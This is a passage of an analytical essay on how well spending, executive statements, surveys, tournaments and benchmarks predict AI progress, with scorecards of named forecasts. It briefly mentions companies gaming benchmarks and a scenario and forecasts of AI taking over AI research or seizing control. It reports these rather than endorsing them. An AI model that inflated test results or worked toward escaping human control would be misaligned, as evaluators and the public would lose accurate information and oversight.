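Comparing statements over time also requires the bias to stay the same, and it may grow as a company prepares to sell shares. Comparisons also fail when the wording changes. In January 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman expressed confidence about how to build AGI, and in July 2026 he said that "we are, like, in the singularity now", but neither statement contains a date.

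Concessions by sceptics avoid some of these problems. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within months, GPT-3.5 could answer questions about this with some consistency. LeCun now expects AGI in "several years", according to 80,000 Hours. He had staked his reputation on the limits of such models and is unlikely to shorten his timeline to please an audience, so his estimate is more persuasive than a similar one from Altman.

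### Pooled opinion and shared errors

Averaging many forecasts can remove individual mistakes, but not mistakes that everyone shares. If each forecaster's date for AGI is typically off by *σ* years, and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation *ρ*, then the average of *n* forecasts is typically off by *σ*√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*) years.

If *σ* is six years and the errors are independent, averaging 100 people cuts the typical error to 0.6 years. With a correlation of 0.3, it falls only to 3.3 years, and adding thousands more people would barely improve it. At that correlation, 1,334 employees are about as informative as three independent forecasters. If half of the 100 people came from each of two groups whose errors were unrelated, the typical error would fall to about 2.4 years. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has a good measure of *ρ* for AGI forecasts.

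Critics of insider opinion have good reason to think that insiders' views are highly correlated. Colleagues see the same internal results, own shares in the same company and often have the same friends. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company of "IPO hopefuls" and effective altruists, who belong to a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers. Much of that movement was worried about powerful AI before Anthropic existed.

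Defenders of insider opinion can reply that some of the correlation between insiders' views is harmless. If a hundred researchers agree because they have all seen the same training curve, their agreement provides about as much evidence as one look at the curve, which is still more than outsiders get. Shared incentives are a bigger problem because they can bias all hundred in the same direction, whatever the curve looks like.

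Knowledgeable people who don't own shares are a partial check on this. Nolan reports a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. The company's critics in that movement have no financial reason to exaggerate its progress, so if they also expect AI to advance quickly, that is some evidence that it will. They may still have picked up that expectation from the same books and friends as Anthropic's employees. Researchers at rival companies have different employers but similar incentives, and academic sceptics have neither shares nor inside access. An outsider who has already heard from a hundred Anthropic employees would still learn more from one person in any of these groups than from a hundred more employees.

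## The case that neither one measures capability

Critics of both signals argue that spending and statements measure what the industry believes about AI, not what AI can do. If the same optimism drives both, their agreement doesn't confirm that the optimism is right.

### Counting one belief twice

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose we initially put the chance of a large capability jump within a year at 20%. Industry leaders are optimistic with 80% probability if the jump is coming and 40% if it isn't. Optimistic leaders spend heavily 90% of the time and, independently, make bold forecasts 90% of the time. Pessimistic leaders do each 10% of the time.

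Heavy spending alone raises the chance of a jump to 31%. An outsider who then treats the bold forecasts as independent evidence as strong as the spending gets 44%, but the correct figure is 33%. The forecasts add little because the spending had already made it likely that the leaders were optimistic. Further signs of optimism couldn't push the figure above one third, which is the chance the outsider would assign if certain that the leaders were optimistic. Only evidence that doesn't depend on the leaders' expectations, such as a test of a model, could raise it further.

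The example also shows the limits of the critics' argument. Leaders are twice as likely to be optimistic when a jump is coming, so their optimism is still evidence, and the outsider should count it once rather than twice or not at all.

### How a forecast can pay for its own evidence

The investor George Soros used the word "reflexivity" for the way beliefs about a market change the market itself. *Reflexivity as Prompt* (2026), which tests language models as financial forecasters, describes a self-reinforcing loop that can push prices away from what earnings justify for a long time before it violently reverses. In AI, the loop could work like this:

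1. Executives forecast that AI will soon do most office work.
2. Investors who believe them buy shares and lend money, so AI companies can raise funds cheaply.
3. The companies spend those funds on chips and data centres.
4. Commentators cite the purchases as proof that well-informed people expect the forecast to come true.
5. More investors believe the forecast, and the next round of spending is larger.

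Spending on AI and optimism about it can reinforce each other without anyone testing a model. Share prices strengthen this loop because, as Brookings' *Is there an AI bubble?* (2025) points out, data centres underpin the expectation of future AI revenue that supports high valuations. Circular financing also strengthens it, because some of the money a supplier provides to its customers comes back as orders.

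Chips are evidence of belief, but developers also use them to build better models, so a forecast that raises enough money may help make itself true. Sarma and colleagues give Moore's law as a precedent. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. The US semiconductor industry then used the trend as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies and investors planned around it. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't follow the trend.

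People who trusted Moore's law in the 1990s were right for many years. But they could not have confirmed it from chipmakers' investment plans, because chipmakers had based those plans on Moore's law. A reflexive forecast can therefore be accurate even when the evidence cited for it is circular. Moore's law still depended on engineers finding a way to make each new generation of chips, whatever the industry believed. The equivalent condition for AI is that extra computing keeps producing better models, and RAND rates the evidence for that only "Medium".

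Forecasts can also affect the progress they predict. Sarma and colleagues note that pessimistic forecasts may reduce investment and slow progress, and that a strong narrative, whether optimistic or pessimistic, may provoke regulation that changes the outcome.

The main difficulty with all such claims is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the forecast. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on political prediction markets, calls this the central methodological challenge for any empirical study of reflexivity. Some of the AI boom would surely have happened even if every executive had kept quiet, because customers were already paying for the products. Reflexivity is a good reason to give less weight to the agreement between spending and talk, but nobody has measured how much less.

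### British railways in the 1840s

In 1847 British investors put about £44 million into railways, when the national government's entire budget was about £50 million. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) reports that nearly all of the money came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. These investors were risking their own money, and *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) argues that not all of them were amateurs.

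Railway investors lost heavily. The best-known index of railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849, according to *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012). Promoters had said that new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile to build and bring in £2,000 a mile each year. Costs tended to be 50% to 100% higher, and yearly revenue on the new lines was mostly between £1,000 and £1,500 a mile. A year's revenue, before running costs, was therefore 2.5% to 5% of the cost of building a line, when investors had expected 10%. There was also fraud, but Odlyzko blames the losses mainly on the forecasts and argues that investors could have seen the problem at the time from reliable data about demand.

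The railways themselves worked, and Britain went from 2,240 miles in service in 1844 to 6,621 in 1850. In 1855 the Economist praised their engineering as an honour to the age, but judged that "commercially, they are great failures".

Spending also lagged behind the change of mood. Share prices peaked in 1845, but investment peaked two years later, and even in 1850 it was higher than in any year before 1845. Investors had lost their enthusiasm by then, but they chose to finish the railway lines and earn a little rather than abandon them and earn nothing. High capital spending on AI could likewise reflect what executives believed when they signed the contracts, not what they believe now.

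The railway boom of the 1830s was about half the size of the 1840s boom. Its first burst of speculation also collapsed, but within a few years many of its projects were succeeding. Odlyzko thinks this experience encouraged the delusions of the 1840s. Both booms involved huge sums and excited promoters, so an observer who watched only the money would have had trouble telling the good investment from the bad one.

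The railway case is better evidence about profits than about capability. By 1845 people knew what a locomotive could do, but investors were wrong about how much the new lines would earn. AI investors are also betting on demand. Some are betting on models that don't exist yet as well, and the railway case is a poor guide to whether that will succeed.

### Telecom fibre around 2000

Odlyzko estimates that companies building long-distance fibre-optic networks in the United States around 2000 spent on the order of $100 billion. Executives at WorldCom, which owned a large part of the internet's backbone, were telling audiences that traffic doubled every 100 days, which is more than twelvefold growth a year. Traffic had grown that fast for a short time in the mid-1990s, but by the end of the decade it was roughly doubling each year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the rate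 WorldCom claimed and about eightfold if it doubled each year.

Many of the companies that laid the fibre failed. WorldCom's bankruptcy in 2002 was the largest in US history at the time, although accounting fraud was also a major cause. The cables stayed in the ground, and later internet businesses used much of the spare capacity.

This case fits the critics' argument more closely than the railways do. The construction matched what executives were saying partly because both were based on the same wrong growth rate, so the match gave investors no further reason to believe that rate. Measuring the traffic would have exposed the error.

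The telecom optimists were right that internet traffic would keep growing fast, but wrong about the rate. A collapse in AI shares wouldn't prove that models had stopped improving, just as the telecom crash didn't prove that the internet had. Both cases are also famous because they ended badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often large investments in a new technology disappoint.

### Waiting for output and productivity

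Economists can instead ignore the expectations and wait for AI to show up in economic output. The best-known version of this approach, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021), defines the singularity as a point after which improvements in computing make the whole economy grow faster and faster. Nordhaus dates it to when growth passes 20% a year.

His model starts from a standard equation for growth:

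*g*(output) = *α* × *g*(effective capital) + (1 − *α*) × *g*(labour)

Suppose effective capital, which is the amount of capital adjusted for how productive it is, grows 10% a year and the workforce doesn't grow. Output then grows 4% a year if capital's share of national income is 40%, but 9% if its share is 90%. Faster output growth then pays for still more capital.

In this model, *α* rises only if firms can replace workers with capital fairly easily. The elasticity of substitution must be above 1, meaning that when capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms raise their ratio of capital to labour by more than 1%. In one simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, growth became explosive after about 70 years.

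Nordhaus proposed six tests of whether this process has started. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) tracks 12 indicators for the US economy, including three of his tests and other series such as interest rates and electricity generation. Stanford called the project the Takeoff Tracker until mid-2026 and now calls it the Transformation Tracker. The table compares the tracker's readings from 1 July 2026 with those in Nordhaus's 2017 draft.

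| Test | Nordhaus, 2017 draft | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Dropped as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral on both measures |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive, but singularity about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped because it could move either way |
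| Information technology's share of capital is rising | Positive, but singularity over 100 years away | Mild on two measures, strong on one |
| Official statistics are missing productivity growth | Negative | Dropped for now as too hard to measure |

Nordhaus got his dates by extending past trends at a steady rate. His own model predicts acceleration, so this method could put the singularity much too late.

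Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) found no decisive evidence of transformation overall in July. Six indicators were neutral, four showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. In May, seven had been neutral, three mild and two strong. Real interest rates moved from neutral to mild between May and July.

To grade an indicator, Stanford simulates how it might have moved after 2019 if it had stayed around its 2010 level. A reading at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th as strong. If nothing had changed, about 2.4 of the 12 indicators should reach at least "mild" by chance. Six did, but several of the indicators overlap, which makes that count less impressive. Both strong readings come from trends that began long before ChatGPT, and Stanford's method is designed to count the continuation of such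 trends as evidence.

The tracker is also partly reflexive, because expectations about AI can move some of its indicators. Building data centres increases the share of computing equipment in the capital stock and can increase electricity generation, whether or not the models they run are useful. Interest rates can rise simply because investors expect a boom. Productivity depends less on expectations, and both productivity measures read neutral.

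In a Federal Reserve note of July 2026, Soto and colleagues came to a similar conclusion. They found that the evidence fitted a buildout phase, not the start of broad worker displacement. They listed three things that might signal a wider change: a lasting job-market shift for groups exposed to AI, productivity gains that accompany capital spending, and a growing productivity gap between the sectors most and least exposed to AI. Naming these in advance makes the finding more useful, because later data can overturn it.

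Economic indicators are late signals of AI progress. Firms have to retrain staff and reorganise work before a new technology raises their productivity, and official statistics miss much of that investment. Measured productivity can therefore stay flat or even dip before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Gains on single tasks also have a smaller effect on overall productivity. A programmer who writes code 10% faster but spends only a fifth of the week writing code saves less than 2% of the week. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, writes in one of its research notes that "we cannot afford to rely on anecdotes or lagging indicators".

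Productivity doesn't measure capability either. It stayed on its earlier trend in the Federal Reserve's figures while capability rose rapidly.

### Testing the models directly

Evaluators prefer to give a model a task and see whether it succeeds. A company's share price can't change a model's answer to a question that wasn't in its training data, so the results of a good test don't depend on what people already believe about the model.

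In a trial that METR published in July 2025, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower when they used AI coding tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A company could have earned revenue from users like these, and quoted their praise, while its product slowed them down. The tools dated from early 2025 and today's are much stronger, so the result is better evidence about how people misjudge AI than about what AI can do now.

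Companies can game tests too, as the FrontierMath and Llama 4 episodes suggest. Sarma and colleagues say outside evaluators often get substantially lower scores than developers report for their own models. They recommend keeping some questions secret, continually adding new ones, and funding the work from outside the leading AI companies. These steps would make cheating harder, but they are expensive.

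Lack of access is harder to fix with money. Anyone can test a public model, but testing an unreleased one requires the company's permission. The company can refuse, or it can redact the evaluator's findings, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment. Companies also hold the best data on how far AI is automating AI research, such as records of who or what wrote each piece of code. Each has a reason not to publish first, because rivals and regulators would learn about that company alone. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the companies agree on standard measures and perhaps share the data through a trusted consortium.

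Even with full access, an evaluator can test only models that already exist. A contract for a data centre that opens in 2028 at least reflects somebody's expectations for that year. Tests can still show whether those people's earlier expectations were right.

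## How accurate public statements have been

Scoring a prediction fairly requires the speaker's exact words, a deadline and an outcome that supporters and critics would both accept. Many well-known statements about AI lack at least one of these. A prediction was too fast if the event hadn't happened by the deadline, and too slow if it happened long before the speaker expected or after the speaker had ruled it out. If both sides can still reasonably say they were right, the prediction was too vague to judge.

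| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, November 2016 | "Within five years, deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | November 2021 | Too fast |
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | AI will "probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Too fast |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Too fast, by a few months in software |
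| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | In three to six months, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Too fast |
| Yann LeCun, 2022 | A model trained on text is "never gonna learn" that an object moves with the table under it | None | Too slow |
| Gary Marcus, March 2022 | "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" | None | Too vague |
| Gary Marcus, January 2025 | AGI will not arrive in 2025 | End of 2025 | Right |
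| Gary Marcus, on a July 2025 forecast | AI solving major open mathematics problems is "pure fantasy" | None | Too slow |
| Press reports, late 2024 | Training ever-bigger models is bringing smaller gains | None | Too vague about the method, too slow about capability |

### Optimistic claims

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades public predictions, marks all four optimistic claims as missed, though they missed by very different amounts.

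The Ledger files Hinton's prediction under "Radiologists obsolete", which is a stronger claim than he made. He predicted that AI would do better than radiologists, and allowed that it might take ten years. He was close on one narrow task. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., January 2020) reported that a Google system beat six radiologists at reading mammograms. But radiologists read many kinds of scan and do other work too. Hinton also said that "people should stop training radiologists now", and hospitals that followed this advice would have run short of radiologists.

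Musk's claim can't be excused in the same way. Two months before his deadline, the best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. He had also told the New York Times in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years, so both of his predictions for 2025 were wrong.

Altman hedged his prediction with "may", so strictly speaking it could not be wrong. OpenAI called 2025 the "year of agents", and by December people were mocking the phrase. 80,000 Hours reports that opinion changed within months, as many software engineers found in early 2026 that coding agents had become reliable enough to be extremely useful. The part of Altman's prediction about company output is harder to defend, because productivity figures still showed no break from trend by July 2026.

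Amodei did not specify whose code he meant. Anthropic has better access to Claude than anyone, but its own figure in June 2026, nine months after his deadline, was "more than 80%". Most companies were probably further behind. The share of code written by AI also doesn't measure how much of a programmer's work AI does. His forecast about entry-level jobs runs to 2030, so it is too early to score.

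### Sceptical claims

LeCun's claim is unusually easy to check because he chose the test himself and said that no text in the world explained the answer. Models began to pass the test within months, and GPT-4 passed it easily. Later models may have been trained on explanations of his example, since people discussed it online after the interview, but that would still mean a model could learn the answer from text, which he had denied.

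In the title of his 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", Gary Marcus didn't specify what would count as a wall or when AI would hit it. Capability has risen steeply since, but Marcus can point to models that still make things up. He did much better with dated claims. For 2025, he predicted that AGI would not arrive, despite Musk's claims, and that companies would hype agents that were still far from reliable. The first prediction was correct, and the second was mostly correct, at least until the last weeks of the year.

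Marcus was much less accurate about mathematics. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee how far AI would get with unsolved problems. Marcus dismissed Schmidt's forecast as "pure fantasy", but about 15 months after Schmidt made it, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

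The reports of late 2024 are the most instructive sceptical case because they were partly true. Industry insiders had told several news outlets that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, was yielding less than before. 80,000 Hours agrees that companies have since scaled up pretraining somewhat more slowly, but says they did so because they had found better uses for their computing power, not because pretraining had stopped working.

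Readers who took an accurate report about one method to mean that AI itself was stalling made a serious mistake. OpenAI had just used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, to build its o1 reasoning model. On a set of science questions where GPT-4 had done little better than guessing, o1 scored 70%, about as well as people with PhDs in the relevant field. Its successor o3 beat them three months later. On the day OpenAI announced o3's results, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company's next big model was behind schedule.

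### Forecasts that changed

Andrej Karpathy, a programmer and founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AI agents produced slop and would need about a decade to work properly. Two months later he tried newer coding agents and wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." He had clearly underestimated how useful agents would be to him in the short term, and people often cite this as a forecast that failed in eight weeks. His forecast of a decade is still open, though, because it was for an agent that a company could hire like an employee or intern. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own work in 2026, none met its standard for an employee.

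Daniel Kokotajlo has moved his AI forecasts both earlier and later. In April 2025 his team published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then improves extremely fast in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a member of the team, explained at the time that 2027 was his single most likely year and that his median had already moved to 2028. Many readers still took 2027 as his central estimate.

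A forecast's most likely year can easily differ from its median. If someone gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and the rest to later years, the most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%. In January 2026, newspapers including the Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had pushed his timeline back. His team replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* that the articles had compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the delay look bigger than it was.

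Kokotajlo had pushed his forecast later, but by April 2026 he had moved it earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that his median estimate for when AI could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, because time horizons were doubling faster than he had assumed and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The team's August review of *AI 2027*, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), found that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, so a year of the scenario was taking roughly 13 to 17 months. Their biggest error was about how prominent AI would become in public opinion. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described, and American companies' security was weaker than it predicted. The scenario also underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning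 $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd. The team was assessing its own predictions and had dropped some older ones from the comparison, but it published both overestimates and underestimates.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecast again in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They concluded that their model had predicted progress that was too slow, and all of them now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. METR's estimate, whose plausible range starts at 1.3, may instead be too high.

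*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how other forecasters also reacted to METR's report. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within a year. Their agreement adds little evidence because they were all responding to the same report.

A forecaster who revises predictions in response to evidence is more useful than one who keeps repeating a date, provided the old forecasts stay public, even though frequent revisions can look unreliable. Kokotajlo's old forecasts are still public, so outsiders can see that he expected public opinion to change faster, and revenue to grow more slowly, than they did, but nobody can yet score his central prediction.

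### Why famous predictions are a biased sample

By 4 September 2026 the Ledger had settled five of the 11 forecasts it tracks, and only one had come true. This 80% failure rate is not a reliable estimate for AI predictions in general, because the site deliberately collects the "loudest" ones, and a forecast is usually loud because it is extreme. The sample is also tiny. Even if the Ledger had picked its forecasts at random, one success in five would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%.

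The bias gets worse because people remember failed predictions more than successful ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forecasters make 100 bold predictions and 60 come true. If journalists later bring up one in 20 of the successes but half of the failures, the public will hear about 3 successes and 20 failures, and will think forecasters are right about 13% of the time instead of 60%.

Early scorecards tend to be unfair to optimists because the earliest predicted dates pass first. Suppose AGI arrives in 2028. A forecaster who predicted 2025 was off by three years and one who predicted 2040 was off by 12, but in 2026 only the first appears to have been wrong.

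Sceptics who say "never", by contrast, can be proved wrong but not right. A single successful model could quickly disprove LeCun's claim about the table, but no number of failed models would have proved it. Collections of sceptical quotations therefore fill up with refuted ones, while sceptics who correctly predicted that nothing dramatic would happen in a given year are hard to remember.

The one successful prediction in the Ledger was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, by 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think did so that July, with 35 points out of 42. Such lists leave out what a broad group of forecasters expected beforehand, so a reader cannot tell how surprising the success was and might take the prediction for the sort of thing enthusiasts always say.

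### Surveys of researchers

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made an early attempt to study predictions systematically in *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012), analysing 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, some from the 1950s. More than a third expected it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and also like those in old predictions that had already failed. This does not prove that experts are no more accurate than anyone else, though people often cite it as proof, because most of the later deadlines had not passed.

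Surveys collect forecasts directly instead of relying on whichever predictions someone wrote down. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that the experts polled gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has since run larger surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. The 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 collectively put the 50% date at 2061, and the 738 surveyed in 2022 put it at 2059, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). The 2,778 surveyed in 2023 put it at 2047.

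In these surveys, the predicted wait for human-level AI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, although a reader of Armstrong and Sotala might expect it to stay constant. ChatGPT appeared between the last two surveys, and the predicted date moved 12 years earlier from one to the other (13 on the survey team's own reanalysis of the 2022 answers).

But these dates depend heavily on the question asked. The 2023 survey also asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, and Grace and colleagues report a 50% date of 2116 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 69 years after the date for machines that outperform humans at every task. If machines can do every task better than people, it is hard to see which occupation they could not do. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to full automation also requiring deployment. Respondents may have understood the question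 that way, but "automatable" means only that automation is possible.

Even the 2047 date depends partly on the analysts' choices. Each respondent gives a few pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement.

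Researchers did better on specific, near-term milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 survey's forecasts in 2023 and found that six milestones had arrived later than the dates by which experts gave them a 50% chance, and six earlier, which is about what well-calibrated forecasters should get. Only one outcome fell outside the experts' 90% confidence ranges, because AI had not mastered the video game Angry Birds as expected.

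This good record did not last. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the survey as the largest of its kind at the time, which is puzzling because the 2023 survey had more respondents. According to Todd, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054, but it took less than two years.

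### Forecasting tournaments and panels

Tournaments go further than surveys by asking for probabilities on questions with a definite answer and scoring the forecasts. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts in AI and other fields, and others were superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting events such as elections and wars. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved.

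| AI result that occurred | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy for yes-or-no forecasts, is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability given and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. On the Olympiad question the experts scored 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95, so both would have done far better by answering 50%. The experts' probability was 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters', which is a modest reason to trust the experts more about AI.

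Across all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public, so there is no reason to trust one group more than the other in general. Both underestimated how fast AI would progress, but general caution about technology doesn't explain this, because they greatly overestimated carbon capture. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

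Individual forecasters in the tournament were no more accurate than a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, though it still did not beat extending the trend. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen, but it would have predicted AI benchmark results very poorly.

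Forecasts made for a single year ahead have been much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares forecasts for the end of 2025 with results. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the best score was 72.6%. The largest of these errors was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. All of these errors are much smaller than the Olympiad one, and forecasters who had seen o3's results in December 2024 had much better information than those of 2022.

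Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over 15 years. AI did this in 2026, so the experts probably expected it too late, though they had not ruled it out.

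The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the panel's best-known result, a median forecast for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These dates are much later than the "few years" that company leaders talk about, but the panel's definition of AGI is demanding. The AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. Most of the panel must also agree that it exists. An executive might announce AGI years before a system met all these conditions.

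In another way, the headline dates are too early, because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On that assumption, the experts gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. If we include the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century, the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

AI progress overtook one of the public's forecasts in the same survey before the survey closed. Between 20 April and 11 May, panellists predicted the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026 at 80% reliability, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, 18 minutes short of the experts' median.

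### Which way each group errs

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. His rule of thumb is that whatever leaders say will happen in six months tends to happen in six to 18 months. This fits Altman's predictions about agents and, at least inside Anthropic, Amodei's about code, but not Musk's predictions.

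The executives, except Musk, were more accurate about what AI would be able to do than about how soon employers would rely on it. The same was true of Hinton, an academic who also worked at Google.

Forecasters have also often underestimated how quickly AI would be deployed. Most panellists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Their errors were biggest for benchmarks, smaller for use and revenue, and hard to detect for the whole economy.

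One cause is that people tend to extend percentage scores in a straight line. Todd, who also wrote the 80,000 Hours article, admits to doing this. After seeing a model's score on a hard test rise from 2% to 4%, people naturally guess that a model at 10% will next reach 12%, but if progress comes in doublings, it will reach 20%. In August 2025 he forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists' forecasts. The best score was about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

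Todd's scorecard covers only one period. Scores on the benchmarks he uses all rose because of reasoning models, so the benchmarks are closer to one test of the forecasters than to several. Anyone who habitually predicts fast progress will look good when progress is fast. If reasoning models had failed in 2024, the same executives would have made the same statements, and superforecasters would now look wise. An investor who doubles every executive's timeline is assuming that the next few years will resemble the last two.

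A good short-term record also does not settle the argument about AGI. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so their accuracy could not show whose distant forecasts to believe. The next group of questions resolves in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance of this at 1% and experts put it at 9%.

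## Chips, memory and factory capacity as a guide to capability

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress after 2022. Hardware figures could have been a better guide for outsiders, but only if they picked the right ones. In 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4, revenue fell by about 4.5% at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The value of semiconductor exports from South Korea, the largest producer of memory chips, fell by almost a quarter. People were buying fewer phones and computers, and AI was still too small a part of the chip market to offset the drop. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity added each quarter was then growing about sixfold a year.

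### From lithography machine to trained model

Lithography machines use light to print an AI chip's circuit patterns on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). TSMC builds up dozens of patterned layers on each wafer and cuts it into chips. In a step called advanced packaging, it then mounts the processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea make most of this memory.

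The finished package is an accelerator, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Hon Hai (Foxconn) and similar companies build accelerators into servers. The servers must go into a data centre before a developer can train a model on them.

| Step | Typical delay | Public figure to watch |
|---|---|---|
| ASML delivers a machine after an order | 6 to 18 months | ASML's sales and yearly backlog |
| Chipmaker installs and tests the machine | 3 to 6 months | TSMC's capital budget |
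| Chipmaker processes a wafer | 3 to 5 months | TSMC's monthly revenue |
| Memory maker produces HBM, in parallel | About 6 months | Korean export prices and volumes |
| Packaging and testing | 1 to 2 months | No regular figure, only company remarks |
| Server assembly and delivery | 1 to 3 months | Hon Hai's monthly revenue |
| Operator fits out a finished building | About 3 months | Satellite images |
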